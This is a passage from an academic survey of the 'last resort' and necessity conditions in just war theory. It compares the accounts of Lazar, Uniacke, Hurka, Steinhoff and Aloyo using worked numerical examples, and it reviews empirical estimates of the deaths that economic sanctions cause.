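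These figures assume that it will be too late to fight if the talks fail. If the government could still fight then, it also has to compare going to war immediately with talking first and fighting only if the talks fail.

In this example, war stops meeting the necessity condition once the talks have more than a 65% chance of success. This is consistent with Lazar's rejection of a threshold, because he objected only to fixing one in advance for every case. The turning point here depends on the stakes. If war would inflict only 2,500 units of harm, the talks would need more than a 77.5% chance to rule it out.

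### What becomes of the objection that there is always another resort

Lazar accepts Walzer's point that war is never literally a last resort, since other options always have some chance of averting the threat. He argues that this doesn't matter, because an alternative rules out war only if it compares well enough with war, and most of the things a state could still try would compare badly.

Suppose the state that has negotiated for thirty days without result could talk for another day, with a 2% chance of stopping the army. The extra day can be expected to save 400 people. War would avert 17,600 more deaths than that and cause 5,000, so it easily meets the necessity condition. The state still has something left to try, as Walzer said, but the argument that seemed to forbid every war fails at its first premise, that a state may fight only after trying every peaceful alternative.

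War can therefore satisfy the last resort condition even when many alternatives remain, if all of them are poor. But a state that has tried fifty alternatives without success may not fight if another is good enough.

Lazar's answer stretches the word "last". Since several options can meet the necessity condition at once, war may count as a last resort while diplomacy remains permissible. It can also count as one on the first day of a crisis. In discussing preventive war, Lazar concedes that neoconservatives were right in principle to argue that a state could satisfy last resort long before its enemy attacked. In practice, he says, we almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its unintended consequences. He wants international law to keep its restrictions for that reason, and he cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of overzealous use of the principle.

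One weakness of the comparative reading is that it does not require a government to try peaceful means first. Such a requirement slows down a government that badly wants a war, whatever it believes about the alternatives. Lazar relies on the law, rather than his moral principle, to provide that restraint.

### How war changes the test

Lazar applies the same necessity test to war and self-defence, but he doesn't think it is equally demanding in both. Someone facing an unprovoked attack in the street can usually be confident that the attack is wrongful, that the attacker's interests count for less and that disabling the attacker will end the danger. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* argues that soldiers can seldom be confident of any of these things. The threat to their country may be exaggerated or even justified, many of the people they kill may not be liable, and killing one more enemy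 soldier contributes almost nothing to victory.

Each of these doubts makes war harder to justify. If the invasion in the earlier example has only an even chance of being real, the expected advantage of war over talks falls from 6,000 deaths averted to 3,000, and war fails the test. Lazar says that with enough uncertainty, necessity could require people to surrender or use nonviolent means that are very unlikely to work.

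Lazar directs this argument at McMahan and others who hold that the same moral principles govern killing in war and killing in self-defence. If they apply the ordinary standard of self-defence to war, they must condemn nearly all killing in war. If they relax it everywhere, they permit too much killing in self-defence. If they relax it only for war, they give up their view. He prefers to relax it only for war, because he finds it implausible that killing in war is so hard to justify.

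War also differs from ordinary self-defence in that people fight it together. Lazar imagines three people, each attacked by a different person. Each can survive alone only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. If each reasonably believes that the others will not cooperate, killing his attacker may be necessary from his point of view. But if the three form a group that could have acted together, the group has killed three people unnecessarily. Lazar argues that armies and states are groups of this kind, so a military campaign must pass the necessity test as a whole.

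He leaves open whose evidence counts when the defender is a group. It might be what the best-informed member knows, what a typical member knows, or what all the members know between them. The choice could determine whether a war is a last resort. If an intelligence analyst has good evidence that the enemy would accept a settlement, but the report never reaches the cabinet, the war may be necessary on the cabinet's evidence but unnecessary on the evidence held across the state.

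### Uniacke's two questions

In her 2018 chapter *The Condition of Last Resort*, Uniacke makes the more modest claim that last resort has the same structure as the necessity condition in self-defence but is not the same condition. She later describes this structure as two questions, whether it is necessary to use force at all and, if so, whether the proposed degree of force is necessary.

Someone who can safely duck a punch does not need to use force, and someone who must use force but can stop the attacker with a push does not need a knife. Similarly, a government can ask first whether it must fight or whether diplomacy would be enough, and then, if it must fight, whether it needs a full invasion or only a limited operation. Both questions come from a general rule against doing needless harm in pursuit of a legitimate cause.

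Uniacke also points out that "necessary" is incomplete until we say what it is necessary for. A government that calls a war necessary has to name the purpose before anyone can check whether something milder would achieve it. Invading a country may be necessary to replace its government but not to make it give up a weapons programme.

Uwe Steinhoff, another philosopher of war, criticised Uniacke's account in a 2021 book. He argued that war differs significantly from individual self-defence and that not all wars are defensive. Uniacke agrees on both points but thinks they do not affect her claim, because she never said that the two conditions were equivalent.

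She seems right about wars that are not defensive. A state may fight to rescue a persecuted minority, recover captives or restore a country's sovereignty, and in each case it makes sense to ask whether force is needed and how much. The objection causes more difficulty for Lazar's definition, which refers to averting an unjustified threat and to the people it endangers. A state that wants to recover a province it lost twenty years ago isn't averting a threat in any ordinary sense. Lazar's wording in the encyclopedia fits such a war better, because there last resort means that there is no less harmful way "to achieve the just cause". The second number in his pairs would then have to measure the good the war achieves as well as the harm it averts.

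The differences between war and self-defence are harder to assess. Lazar's arguments about uncertainty and collective action suggest large differences, but these affect how demanding necessity is and whose options count, and a state can still ask both of Uniacke's questions. Steinhoff thinks the difference goes deeper. In *Reply to Critics* (2023), he defends his claim that necessity and proportionality, which are separate conditions in self-defence, must merge in just war theory. Uniacke denies that they must merge.

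Uniacke and Lazar may also seem to disagree about peaceful measures that do great harm. In the earlier example, sanctions would kill 3,000 people and an air campaign with the same result would kill 300. Taken literally, Uniacke's first question counts against the air campaign, because the sanctions would work without force. On Lazar's test, the sanctions are the more harmful option, so their availability doesn't count against the air campaign. But when Uniacke applies her question to war, she asks whether "inherently less harmful measures" are unavailable or inadequate. If that means less harmful in the circumstances, the sanctions do not qualify, and the two accounts agree.

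They differ more over what kind of judgement necessity involves. Uniacke thinks it is mainly prediction. Her example is a driver with an expired licence who has called an ambulance for a badly injured person and must decide how long to wait before driving to the hospital. She allows that such decisions also involve judgements about acceptable risk, but Lazar's cases suggest that these can matter more than the predictions. The defender who can disarm his attacker with a 0.85 chance of success, or kill her with a 0.9 chance, has all the predictions he needs, but he still has to decide whether the extra 0.05 is worth her life. That looks very much like a judgement of proportionality.

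## The view that necessity is a comparative form of proportionality

Thomas Hurka thinks that we judge necessity by comparing judgements of proportionality. Like Lazar, he holds in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) that last resort is the necessity condition for going to war.

Hurka calls the two conditions independent, because a war can meet either one without meeting the other, but he also says that necessity is "derivative" from proportionality. These claims are consistent. On his view, proportionality is like the pass mark in an exam, and last resort is like a prize for the highest score. A student can pass without winning the prize, and in a weak year the prizewinner may fail, but the same scores determine both results.

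### Ranking the options

Hurka finds each option's net effect by subtracting the relevant harms from the relevant benefits. A war is proportionate only if its net effect is "sufficiently positive", and it is a last resort only if its net effect is better than that of every alternative.

Suppose a state facing an aggressor can choose between war, sanctions and diplomacy. The figures below are invented and measure morally weighted expected harm.

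| Option | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Sanctions | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| Diplomacy | 0 | 20 | +20 |

War is proportionate here because it averts much more harm than it inflicts. It is also a last resort because its net effect is the best of the three options. Diplomacy harms nobody but leaves the aggressor free to do most of the damage.

Now suppose that sanctions would avert 65 units of harm instead of 50. Their net effect would rise to +55, which is better than war's +50. War would do as much harm and good as before, so it would still be proportionate, but it would no longer be a last resort.

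A war can also be a last resort without being proportionate. Suppose war would inflict 40 units of harm to avert 30, and the only other way of resisting the aggressor would inflict 30 to avert 10. War is the better of the two, with a net harm of 10 rather than 20, but both inflict more harm than they avert, so the state should put up with the wrong.

The figure for each alternative has to include what happens if it fails. Hurka points out that failed diplomacy may give an aggressor time to strengthen its army, which would make the eventual war bloodier. If there is a 25% chance of this, and the later war would do 40 more units of harm, the net effect of diplomacy falls by 10, from +20 to +10.

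This method lets Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), answer Walzer's objection much as Lazar does. Another diplomatic meeting is one more option to compare with war, and it rules out war only if its net effect is at least as good.

Hurka says "sufficiently positive" rather than just "positive" because he gives the harm that a war directly causes more weight than the good it does. How we include that extra weight affects whether war is a last resort. Suppose the figures in the table do not yet include it and harm inflicted should count double. The net effect of war would fall to +10 and that of sanctions to +30, so war would be proportionate but not a last resort. If we instead left the figures unchanged and required a surplus of at least 10 before calling a war proportionate, war would still have the better net effect, at +50 compared with +40 for sanctions. Doubling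 the harm fits Hurka's account better. For last resort, he also asks whether the additional benefits of war justify its additional harms, which include the deaths of people whom the state would kill.

### Where Lazar's test permits more

An option passes the test in Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* if, compared with each less harmful option, the extra harm it averts justifies the extra harm it inflicts. On the figures in the table, war passes because it inflicts 30 more units than sanctions to avert 40 more, and 40 more than diplomacy to avert 70 more. Sanctions pass because they inflict 10 more units than diplomacy to avert 30 more. Diplomacy has no harm to justify, so the state may choose any of the three. If sanctions instead averted 65 units, war would fail, because it would inflict 30 more units than sanctions to avert only 25 more. The state could still choose sanctions or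 diplomacy.

Only one option can come first in Hurka's ranking. He uses the ranking to decide whether a state may go to war, and he doesn't say that milder options must pass the same test. If they had to, sanctions in the original example would fail, since war has a better net effect. A state that imposed sanctions instead of fighting, in order to avoid bloodshed, would then be acting wrongly, a result that Lazar's test avoids.

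The two tests usually agree about war itself, and a little algebra shows why. Let *h* be the harm that war inflicts and *a* the harm it averts, and let *h*′ and *a*′ be the same quantities for a less harmful alternative. War passes Lazar's comparison if

*h* − *h*′ ≤ *a* − *a*′

which we can rearrange as

*a* − *h* ≥ *a*′ − *h*′.

So war passes if its net effect is at least as good as that of the alternative. This is almost exactly Hurka's condition, except that Hurka requires war to be *better* than every alternative, while Lazar allows a tie. If sanctions averted 60 units, they and war would both have a net effect of +50, and only Lazar would permit the war.

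The tests differ more seriously when an alternative does more harm than war. Suppose a limited air campaign would inflict 10 units of harm and avert 50, while comprehensive sanctions would inflict 30, through hunger and disease, and avert 90. The sanctions have the better net effect (+60 versus +40), so the air campaign is not a last resort on Hurka's formula. On Lazar's test, the sanctions cannot count against the campaign because they are more harmful.

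Hurka may not want this result, because he introduces last resort as a condition that forbids war when "less destructive means" would achieve the same benefits, and the sanctions are more destructive than war. But his formula compares war with every alternative. To choose between the tests, we have to decide whether a state that uses force must do the most net good it can or need only avoid doing harm that isn't worth doing.

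### Compared with what?

We can't say how much harm a war averts without saying what would happen without the war. Hurka's example is a war to remove a brutal dictator. The war will kill 10,000 civilians, but the dictator would kill 100,000 if he stayed in power. Proportionality depends on the net saving of 90,000 lives, which we can calculate only by comparing the war with a baseline in which nobody fights it.

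In his 2005 article, Hurka used a baseline of doing nothing, meaning that the state carries on as it would have if no just cause had arisen. By the time he wrote *Proportionality and Necessity*, he had found two problems with using whatever a state would otherwise do as the baseline.

One problem with this comparison is that what a state would otherwise do might be terrible. Suppose a state is considering an immensely destructive war over a trivial wrong, and if it doesn't fight this war, it will fight an even more destructive one with no just cause. The first war would be less bad than the second, but that can't make it proportionate. Hurka therefore excludes from the comparison any alternative that would itself be wrong.

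The other problem concerns two states that are considering identical wars. If they stay at peace, one will spend the money on welfare for its poor and the other on tax breaks for its rich, which is less beneficial but permissible. If we compare each war with what the state would otherwise do, the first state's war gives up more good and so is less likely to be proportionate. Hurka thinks that a state's willingness to do more good at home should not make its war harder to justify. He concludes that the baseline should be the least beneficial alternative that morality permits, which is the same for both states.

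McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, objects that this baseline counts benefits in war's favor that should not count. Suppose the worst thing a state could permissibly do instead of fighting is to collect debts from poor countries, and that it would leave those debts uncollected if it went to war. Compared with that baseline, the war benefits the poor countries, and McMahan finds it arbitrary that this benefit would help to outweigh the deaths of innocent bystanders.

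He finds other baselines no better. If we use the permissible alternative the state would most likely choose, proportionality depends on the state's inclinations. If we use the best permissible alternative, proportionality becomes a requirement to do as much good as possible. McMahan proposes counting only the good and bad effects that the war causes, including its prevention of harm by others, and ignoring whatever the state would have done with its time and money.

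Hurka could reply to the debt example by appealing to his view that only certain benefits can help to justify a war, since debt relief unrelated to the war's cause is presumably not one of them. But his baseline would then serve mainly to stop a state's forgone good works from counting against its war, and McMahan's proposal does that more directly.

The choice of baseline matters much less for last resort than for proportionality. As long as the same kinds of benefit and harm count, changing the baseline raises or lowers the net effect of every option by the same amount. Suppose a different baseline takes 55 units off each option in the table. War falls from +50 to −5, sanctions from +40 to −15 and diplomacy from +20 to −35. War is now disproportionate, but it is still the best option. People who disagree about the baseline may disagree about whether a war is proportionate, yet agree that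 it is better than the alternatives.

### Which benefits count

Hurka's calculation leaves out some benefits, which he thinks are irrelevant. If it included every benefit, it would be a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. If soldiers are bored with training and would enjoy a fight, their pleasure does nothing to justify one. Similarly, a disproportionate war would not become proportionate because it would end a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s.

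Benefits that belong to the just cause, such as stopping an invasion or a genocide, clearly count. Hurka adds what he calls conditional just causes, which cannot justify a war on their own but count once a state has some other just cause. They include disarming an aggressor, deterring future aggression and ending lesser humanitarian wrongs. He thinks, for example, that most people would reject a war fought only to end the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban had given the United States a just cause by harbouring terrorists, many people counted ending that oppression as a further benefit of the 2001 war.

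Conditional causes can determine whether a war is a last resort. Before the Gulf War of 1991, some governments wanted to negotiate Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait, which would have required concessions, perhaps over disputed islands on the border. The United States and its closest allies insisted on "no rewards for aggression". In Hurka's terms, they counted deterrence among the benefits of war, and so ruled out a settlement that might otherwise have been morally better.

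The worked example shows how easily this can change the result. Sanctions that avert 65 units of harm have a net effect of +55, compared with +50 for war. If war would also avert 10 units of harm by deterring future aggression, its net effect rises to +60 and it becomes a last resort again. Nobody can measure deterrence that precisely, so a government that wants to fight can always claim that a settlement would encourage other aggressors. Hurka offers a partial safeguard by requiring the original wrong to be serious. A neighbour's wrongful imprisonment of one citizen, for example, would not entitle a state to start a war to deter aggression. But once a government has a serious cause, the safeguard does not limit how much weight it gives to deterrence.

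Some economic benefits may also count, depending on how the war produces them. Hurka imagines that in 1990 Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil, damaging the world economy. Many people would say that preventing this damage would have strengthened the case for war. Hurka tentatively suggests that this benefit counts because ending the occupation would itself prevent the damage, whereas the economic boost from wartime spending comes only from the means of fighting. He notes that this distinction doesn't work for every good, since the pleasure citizens take in a victory seems irrelevant even though it comes from achieving the just cause.

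He is much less selective about harms. If a war would cause a recession or otherwise damage the world economy, or would prevent the creation of great art, that can help make it disproportionate, even though ending a recession would not count in its favor.

### Which alternatives count

The same restriction limits the relevant alternatives to other ways of achieving the war's benefits. Hurka accepts that the United States might have done more good by spending the money that the Gulf War cost on development aid to Africa. A consequentialist would then conclude that the war was wrong. Hurka denies that the aid bears on last resort, because it would have done nothing to get Iraq out of Kuwait. A cheaper or less harmful way of making Iraq leave would have counted, even if it did little good elsewhere.

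If a war has several relevant benefits, an alternative gets credit only for those it would also achieve. Hurka thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not a last resort for dealing with weapons of mass destruction, since United Nations inspectors could have done that. But inspections would not have ended Saddam's dictatorship, so anyone who counts ending it as a relevant benefit has to ask whether it was worth the war's additional destruction. Hurka thinks even both benefits together were too small to justify the war.

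McMahan agrees that the other uses of a state's money are irrelevant to both necessity and proportionality, but he thinks they may still make a war wrong. In his example, a state can afford either to fight a war of humanitarian intervention, which would save 10,000 people from wrongful killing, or to eradicate a disease, which would save 100,000. The war may satisfy both conditions, and the state may have no duty to take either option. Even so, McMahan thinks it arguable that if the state takes one, it must eradicate the disease. The war would save 90,000 fewer lives, and it would kill bystanders and soldiers, whereas eradicating the disease would only cost money.

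McMahan calls this controversial and is less sure of it because the two projects would help different people. If he is right, just war theory needs another condition, forbidding some wars because they prevent a state from pursuing a more important goal. He would not make this condition part of international law, since he thinks it would be futile to hold states legally liable merely because they could have done more good elsewhere.

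His proposal seems better than stretching last resort to cover the disease, because war could be the best way to stop a massacre even if stopping the massacre is not the best use of the money.

### Lazar's proof that a necessary harm is proportionate

Hurka says that a war can be a last resort and yet be disproportionate. Lazar argues that in self-defence a harm can't be necessary without also being proportionate, provided that the defender could choose to do no harm. His proof rests on what happens when we compare a harmful act with doing nothing:

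1. A harmful act is proportionate if the harm it averts is enough to justify the harm it inflicts.
2. A harmful act is necessary only if, compared with every less harmful option, the extra harm it averts is enough to justify the extra harm it inflicts.
3. Doing nothing is less harmful than any harmful act, so it is one of the options in this comparison.
4. Doing nothing inflicts no harm and averts none. Compared with it, the extra harm that an act inflicts is all the harm it inflicts, and the extra harm it averts is all the harm it averts.
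5. So a necessary act must pass the test of proportionality.

In the algebra above, if the alternative is doing nothing, *h*′ and *a*′ are both zero and Lazar's condition reduces to *h* ≤ *a*. A necessary war is therefore also proportionate. But a proportionate war can be unnecessary, as it is when sanctions avert 65 units of harm.

Lazar's conclusion conflicts with Hurka's claim only because they compare war with different alternatives. In the earlier example, war would inflict 40 units of harm to avert 30. Neither Lazar nor Hurka would permit it, but Hurka can still call it a last resort if the only other way of achieving the same benefits is worse, because he doesn't count doing nothing as an alternative. Lazar does, so the war fails his test.

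Lazar describes a case in which the defender can't avoid doing harm. An attacker is about to break a man's wrist. The man's foot is on a pressure pad that will fire a lethal dart into the attacker if the man leaves it there. If he lifts his foot, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because it does less harm than the only other option and protects his wrist just as well. But the harm is disproportionate, because a year in hospital is too much to inflict on someone to prevent a broken wrist.

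Lazar thinks the man should lift his foot, but he counts this as the lesser of two wrongs, not as justified self-defence. This is one reason Lazar keeps proportionality as a separate condition. He describes it as picking out the options that would be permissible if there were no others. Necessity then selects among them.

He also claims that necessity guarantees proportionality whenever the defender has a proportionate option, even if he can't avoid doing some harm. He adds to the example a third dart that would give the attacker a headache and have a good chance of saving the man's wrist. Putting the attacker in hospital is now unnecessary as well as disproportionate. In general, if the milder option is proportionate, then *a*′ − *h*′ is at least zero. An act that passes Lazar's comparison with that option must have a net effect at least as good, so it is proportionate too.

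This argument works only if the proportionate option is the less harmful one. Suppose a defender must choose between inflicting 10 units of harm to avert 5 and inflicting 20 to avert 30. The milder act is disproportionate, but it passes Lazar's test because no available option is less harmful. It would fail under Hurka's ranking, since its net effect is −5 and the other's is +10. This difference between the tests probably matters little for the decision to go to war, because a state considering war usually has the less harmful option of not fighting.

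In his later entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar suggests simplifying the two conditions by making necessity a comparison of all the available options, including doing nothing, and not only those that might avert or reduce the threat. Necessity would then "subsume proportionality", which would be one of these comparisons. Hurka instead starts with proportionality and gets necessity by comparing the results.

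Lazar calls this a technical point with "little substantive payoff". That seems right when a state is free to do nothing, because a disproportionate war is impermissible under either arrangement. But dropping proportionality altogether would make a difference in a case like that of the pressure pad. We could not say that the man who puts his attacker in hospital is acting out of proportion to the threat.

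### Steinhoff's case for merging the two

Steinhoff wants to merge necessity and proportionality in the opposite direction, by making necessity part of proportionality. In *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law* (2021), he keeps just cause, right intention and proportionality as the conditions for going to war. In his view, governments must still consider the alternatives to war, and "last resort" is a label for the part of the proportionality assessment that deals with them.

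One of his arguments concerns how reliable an alternative has to be. Uniacke, who rejects the merger, quotes him as saying that a means which is "insufficiently reliable" is "thus disproportionate". Her own example helps to show why someone might think so. Children are suffering from the heat in a locked car, and a passer-by can smash the window with somebody else's valuable antique war club or try a screwdriver, which might not break the glass. Uniacke says using the club may be necessary because the screwdriver is much less reliable.

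Suppose the screwdriver has a 90% chance of working in time. With children in the car, a 10% chance of failure is far too high, and the passer-by should use the club. If there were only a bag of shopping in the car, the owner of the club could reasonably insist on the screwdriver. The two cases differ only in how much we would lose if the screwdriver failed. To decide whether it is reliable *enough*, we have to weigh that loss against the value of the club, which is what we do when we judge proportionality. A government deciding whether diplomacy is reliable enough has to weigh the stakes in the same way.

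Steinhoff also finds support in the legal defence of necessity, which lawyers sometimes call a "balance of interests" defence. It can protect someone who breaks the law to prevent something worse, as Uniacke's driver with the expired licence does. The defence fails if a licensed driver was available, because the person could then have been helped without anyone breaking the law. On Steinhoff's view, weighing the interests properly already takes such alternatives into account.

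Steinhoff merges the conditions in war but not in self-defence. One reason to do so is that someone defending himself in the street usually harms only his attacker, whereas a war also harms many people who are not liable to be harmed. To justify harming them, a state must show, like the driver, that doing so is the lesser evil.

The merger is part of a broader attempt to shorten the list of conditions. In *Just Cause and 'Right Intention'*, Steinhoff argues that nobody can know whether a state has a just cause without knowing whether the war would be proportionate. He sees it as an advantage of his account that it addresses proportionality only once, rather than under just cause and again under its own heading.

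Hurka had come close to the same position in 2005, when he wrote that proportionality can "incorporate last-resort considerations" if we extend it to comparisons between options. But he also distinguished a war that is disproportionate in itself from one that is disproportionate only compared with an alternative. In the worked example, once sanctions avert 65 units of harm, he would say that war is still proportionate in itself but disproportionate compared with sanctions. If necessity is part of proportionality, as Steinhoff holds, the war has become disproportionate, even though it would do no more harm and no less good than before. Uniacke objects that this view confuses the comparison between war and its alternatives with the comparison between the harm of war and the wrong it is meant to prevent.

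## The view that last resort should be dropped

Steinhoff keeps "last resort" as a label for one part of the proportionality assessment. Aloyo would drop even the label. He thinks a government that takes the condition seriously may have to choose a peaceful policy that kills more innocent people than a war would.

Aloyo considers four versions of last resort and argues that each either gives the wrong answer or adds nothing to just war theory. The strict and reasonable-chance versions require a state to try peaceful means first, either all of them or only the promising ones. What he calls "necessity last resort" permits war only if no peaceful means could achieve the just cause. All three can require the deadlier policy, because they rank peaceful means above violent ones regardless of how many people each would kill. The fourth version, which he takes mainly from Lango, lets a state skip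 a peaceful measure that would be substantially more awful than war. This avoids the deadlier policy, but Aloyo argues that it does so only by repeating what proportionality already requires. He concludes that just war theory would be better without last resort.

Aloyo defines violence as the direct use of physical force against another person's body. Sanctions are therefore nonviolent under his definition, even if they cause many people to go hungry. The peace researcher Johan Galtung used the word much more broadly, so that a death from tuberculosis counts as violence if the patient could not afford a readily available treatment. Aloyo thinks his argument would still hold under the broader definition, since he could restate it as a demand to minimise violence in Galtung's sense.

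Lazar's test already counts the harm that sanctions do, so it belongs with Lango's version and not with "necessity last resort", despite the name. Only the charge of redundancy applies to Lazar's test.

### Two cases

Aloyo (2014) gives the figures for his main example in *The Last of Last Resort*, a working paper that preceded the article. Country X has a just cause for war against country Y, and only two policies can achieve it, with equal chances of success. War would kill 50,000 people, 25,000 of them innocent. Sanctions would kill 100,000, 50,000 of them innocent. The first three versions of last resort require the sanctions, which would kill 25,000 more innocent people than war and achieve nothing more.

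Taken literally, May's and McMahan's formulas have this result because they compare means only by how violent and how effective they are. It is hard to believe that either would choose the sanctions. Most theorists who write this way probably assume, as Uniacke does explicitly, that the peaceful option is also the less harmful one. The example shows that the formulas are incomplete, but few who use them would defend this implication.

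Aloyo also discusses the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which the killers murdered an estimated 500,000 to 800,000 people in about three months. He supposes that, soon after it began, talks had a reasonable chance of ending the slaughter, according to the best estimates, but would take two weeks to do so. At the average rate of killing, roughly 80,000 to 125,000 people would die in that time, though the real killing was fastest at the start, and perhaps 250,000 people died in just over two weeks. He also supposes that armed intervention would kill half as many people as would die during the talks, and that fewer than half of those it killed would be innocent. If 100,000 people would die during the talks, intervention would kill 50,000, fewer than 25,000 of them innocent. He doesn't say how many people the killers would murder before the troops could stop them.

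A supporter of the reasonable-chance version can reply to the Rwandan case that a state need only give talks a reasonable time, and that two weeks is far too long when thousands of people are dying every day. But to reach that answer, she has to compare the deaths during the talks with the deaths in an intervention, and Aloyo would say that she is now judging proportionality. A shorter time limit doesn't help with the sanctions case, because the sanctions themselves kill people and would be worse than war even if they worked on schedule.

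In another case from the working paper, sanctions have a 51% chance of success, war has a 95% chance, and both put innocent people at the same risk. If a 51% chance counts as reasonable, the reasonable-chance version requires the sanctions. If they fail, the state may face a later war that kills far more people and is less likely to succeed.

Aloyo is more cautious about Syria, where outside powers chose negotiations and sanctions over open military intervention. He argues that the chance of a negotiated peace was not, by itself, a good enough reason to stay out, but he does not claim that those powers should have intervened.

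### How many people sanctions kill

Invented figures can show that a principle is flawed, but the flaw would matter little in practice if peaceful measures never killed on the scale of a war. Aloyo's real-world example is the sanctions that the United Nations imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. He cites Joy Gordon's *Invisible War* (2010), which estimates that the sanctions killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, many of them children. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute such high figures.

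Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace the most influential estimates of child deaths under sanctions in Iraq to surveys that relied on Saddam Hussein's government for field staff. After a small survey in Baghdad in 1995, two researchers suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children, but interviewers who went back to the same women in 1996 and 1997 could not confirm many of the deaths. In 1999 Unicef ran a much larger survey of 24,000 households in the government-controlled centre and south. The results suggested that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

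Three large household surveys since the invasion of 2003 have found no such rise. They put the rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight increase around 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted. They accept that sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, but point out that Iraq had a rationing system and its government became better at evading the restrictions.

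Researchers had also produced much lower estimates. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts two of them. For 1991 to 1998, Blacker and colleagues attributed 380,000 to 480,000 deaths of children under five to the 1991 war and the sanctions together. Mason and colleagues estimated at most 68,000 excess deaths for 1991 to 1996. The data on child mortality no longer support a toll in the hundreds of thousands, though the sanctions may well have killed many people.

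Cross-country studies provide better evidence than Iraq does. Allen and Lektzian (2013), in *Economic sanctions*, compared the public health effects of sanctions with those of civil and interstate wars, and found that sanctions that badly damaged the target's economy had effects similar to those of major wars. Aloyo quotes their finding that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy by more than twice as much as major conflicts did. But Allen and Lektzian also found that sanctions with little economic effect did no substantial damage to health, which suggests that a government can often avoid Aloyo's problem by choosing narrower sanctions, if those would still work.

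Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2019), in *Sanctioned to Death?*, criticise the method behind this comparison. Countries under sanctions often have wars and failing economies already, so researchers have to separate the effect of the sanctions from the effects of the troubles that provoked them. Allen and Lektzian tried to do so using a measure of military conflict. This would work only if conflict affected health solely by making sanctions more likely, but their own results show that conflict harms health directly. Gutmann and colleagues instead compared countries under sanctions with a control group of otherwise similar countries, using data on 98 poorer and newly industrialised countries from 1977 to 2012. They found that the average episode of UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and the average US episode by 0.4 to 0.5 years.

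The largest estimate comes from Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health), which covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They too weighted the countries without sanctions to resemble those with them, and they checked that mortality rose only after sanctions began. They estimate that from 2012 to 2021, sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). Over the same period, battles killed about 106,000 people a year, and some estimates of all war deaths, including civilians, are around half a million a year. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6% in their first three years and by more than 10% from the seventh year on.

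Gutmann and colleagues found that UN sanctions were the most harmful kind. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect for UN sanctions, although they say that their data cannot rule out a large one. The disagreement matters here because the UN imposed the sanctions in Aloyo's Iraqi example.

Their worldwide total also combines many countries, so it doesn't show whether a particular set of sanctions is worse than a particular war. On average, the extra deaths come to about 0.02% of a sanctioned country's population each year. In a country of 20 million, that is 4,000 deaths a year, and it would take 25 years to reach the 100,000 deaths in Aloyo's example. A short air campaign might kill fewer people than that, but a full invasion could easily kill more.

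All these estimates depend on what would have happened without the sanctions, which researchers still dispute. Weisbrot had earlier co-written a paper blaming sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela in 2017 and 2018. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* rejects that figure for lack of a proper counterfactual. Rodríguez (2026), in *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, makes a similar complaint against Santos and colleagues, whose work supports the view that sanctions can leave people better off. He says their result assumes an economic collapse larger than any on record.

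Iran's experience suggests that sanctions don't always raise the death rate quickly. Few countries have faced sanctions as long or extensive, but Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in Iran's life expectancy to match the major changes in sanctions. Majdzadeh suspects that the harm was cushioned or took other forms, since the supply of medicine and the continuity of treatment were repeatedly strained. Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* goes further, saying that the sanctions before 2015 "shattered" Iran's health system.

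Most of the evidence suggests that sanctions do harm. *The human consequences of economic sanctions*, published by the Center for Economic and Policy Research, reports that 19 out of 20 cross-country studies found significant damage, though the damage ranges from lost trade to child deaths. (The Center also funded the Lancet study.) It seems safe to say that sanctions that wreck an economy can kill a great many people. But these studies compare sanctions with no sanctions, or with wars that other states fought for other reasons. Aloyo needs a case in which sanctions killed more innocent people than a war *for the same aim* would have, and we still have to guess how many such a war would have killed.

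### Whether violence matters in itself

Aloyo holds that harms should be judged by how severe they are, how many innocent people suffer them and whether anyone who suffers them is liable, and that there is nothing "inherently morally special" about violence. In one of his examples, a state imposes sanctions to make civilians so miserable that they overthrow a brutal dictator. If the state bombed them for the same purpose, almost everyone would say it was wrongly targeting civilians, and deliberately depriving them of food seems no better. The example is fairly realistic. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, policymakers have in some cases acknowledged that worse living conditions are part of how US sanctions are meant to work.

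Similarly, a government that secretly poisons a city's water supply need not use direct physical force against anyone's body, but the poisoning is surely as bad as shooting the same number of people.

Still, violent and peaceful policies often differ in other ways that do matter. As in Lango's Darfur debate, the negotiators in the Rwandan case only fail to prevent murders, whereas the intervening army kills innocent people itself. If 100,000 innocent people would die during talks and intervention would kill 25,000, intervention is no longer better if killing counts at least four times as heavily as failing to save.

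Sanctions fall in between, because their effects depend partly on the targeted government, which decides who gets the food and medicine that remain. During the 1990s, some observers blamed Saddam for the suffering in Iraq, while others blamed the United States and Britain for insisting on the sanctions. If Saddam's share of the blame reduces theirs, a death under sanctions may count for less against the states that imposed them than a death from their own bombs. If each death under sanctions counted half as much, the 50,000 innocent deaths under sanctions in Aloyo's figures would weigh the same as the 25,000 in the war.

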